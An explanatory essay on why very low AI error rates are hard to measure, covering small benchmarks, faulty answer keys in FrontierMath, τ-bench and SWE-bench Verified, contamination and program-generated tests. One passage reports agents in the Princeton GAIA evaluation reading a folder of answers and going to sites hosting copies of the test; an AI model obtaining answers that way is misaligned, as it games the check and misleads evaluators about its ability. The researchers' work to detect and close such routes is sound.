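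Astra got one of 41 FrontierMath problems wrong, but a test this small can't measure its error rate precisely. If those problems are a random sample of all problems of that kind, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.06% to 13%. The error rate was 95% in July 2025, so it could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 7 to 1,500.

Running the same questions again does not solve this, because a model that has learned something false will probably fail the same question every time. Five runs of 165 questions give 825 attempts, but the extra attempts mostly show how consistent the model is on those questions and are little evidence of how it would do on others. Repeated runs can still show instability that the total score does not. GPT-5 Pro solved six FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same.

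Large tests are also expensive. At the FrontierMath Erdős budget of $300 per problem, testing each model on 30,000 problems could cost $9 million. Experts would have to write the problems, and if each took ten hours to write and check, the whole set would take one person about 150 years of full-time work.

Ordinary use provides far more trials than any test, but usually nobody knows which answers were right. Driving is easier to monitor because crashes are hard to miss. Patel says a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles. A driverless car would have to travel about 1.2 million miles without a mistake to show that it was at least as good.

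### Wrong answer keys

These calculations assume that the test's answer key is right. If 1% of the key is wrong, a perfect model is marked wrong on 1% of the questions. If a model's true error rate fell a thousandfold, from 10% to 0.01%, its measured error rate would fall only about elevenfold, from about 10.9% to 1.01%.

Real answer keys are often much worse than that. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it thought most of these errors were real. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the full set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Specialist mathematicians had written and vetted all of them.

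Earlier checks had found far fewer faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found faults affecting scores on two Tier 4 problems. One was a bug in the marking program that caused it to reject correct solutions from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2.

Tests of practical tasks have similar faults. An outside team found errors, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton study used only the other 26. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers dropped the faulty tasks. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident if a faulty task counts that answer as wrong.

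SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of them that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct programs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set.

Auditing the tasks that models fail is a good way to find tests that reject right answers, but most tests that accept wrong answers are among the tasks that models pass. Correcting only the failed tasks therefore makes error rates look lower than they are. An AI reviewer will also miss a wrong answer in the answer key if it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it, and other models that make that mistake will then be marked correct.

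A test can measure an error rate of 0.01% only if fewer than one in 10,000 answers in its answer key is wrong. To confirm that by sampling, people or programs that almost never make mistakes would have to check about 30,000 of those answers.

### Contamination

A faulty answer key usually makes a model's error rate look too high, while contamination makes it look too low. A test is contaminated if its questions and answers were in the model's training data, because the model may then score well by remembering them. If a model remembers half the answers and has a true error rate of 10% on the rest, its measured error rate is 5%. For a true error rate of 10% to look like 0.01%, the model would have to remember 99.9% of the answers, which is possible if the whole test has been public for years. Marcus noted that a perfect MMLU score might be suspicious, because it could mean that the model had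 memorised the test.

Benchmark makers can look for contamination by keeping some questions secret from AI developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the secret ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With so few problems, the comparison could miss a moderate amount of contamination.

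Another way is to write new questions. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on a new one that used vulnerabilities from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new one. Contamination could explain part of the drop, but OpenAI did not match the two versions for difficulty, so the new tasks may be harder.

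The Princeton researchers kept the tasks the same but had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, adding the abbreviations, typing errors and sentence fragments of real users without changing the meaning. Agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. The loss could come from relying on familiar wording or from misreading untidy requests. Rewording leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that had memorised the answers could still use them. A stricter test of memorisation would change the facts or numbers in a question so that its answer changes too.

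An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. The Princeton team found that its software had given agents access to a folder containing the GAIA answers. File names also revealed which test the agents were taking, and many went straight to websites that hosted copies of it. The team removed the answers, disguised the file names and blocked common sites before publishing its final results.

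### Tests that a program can generate and mark

A program that generates new tasks and checks the results avoids most of these difficulties. It can produce as many tasks as researchers want, no model can have seen them all, and nobody has to write an answer key. FrontierMath Erdős already automates the marking. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in the formal language Lean, and Lean's proof checker decides whether the proof is valid. No model could have memorised the solutions, because the conjectures were unsolved when the test was made, but the test contains only 68 of them.

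In the Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, a voting system made 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, which by the 3/n rule puts its error rate below about three in a million. Without voting, the same model got about one move in a thousand wrong, so errors fell at least 350-fold if the moves count as independent trials. That assumption is doubtful, because the model's errors tended to fall on the same steps. About three million moves without a mistake would have been enough to show a thousandfold fall.
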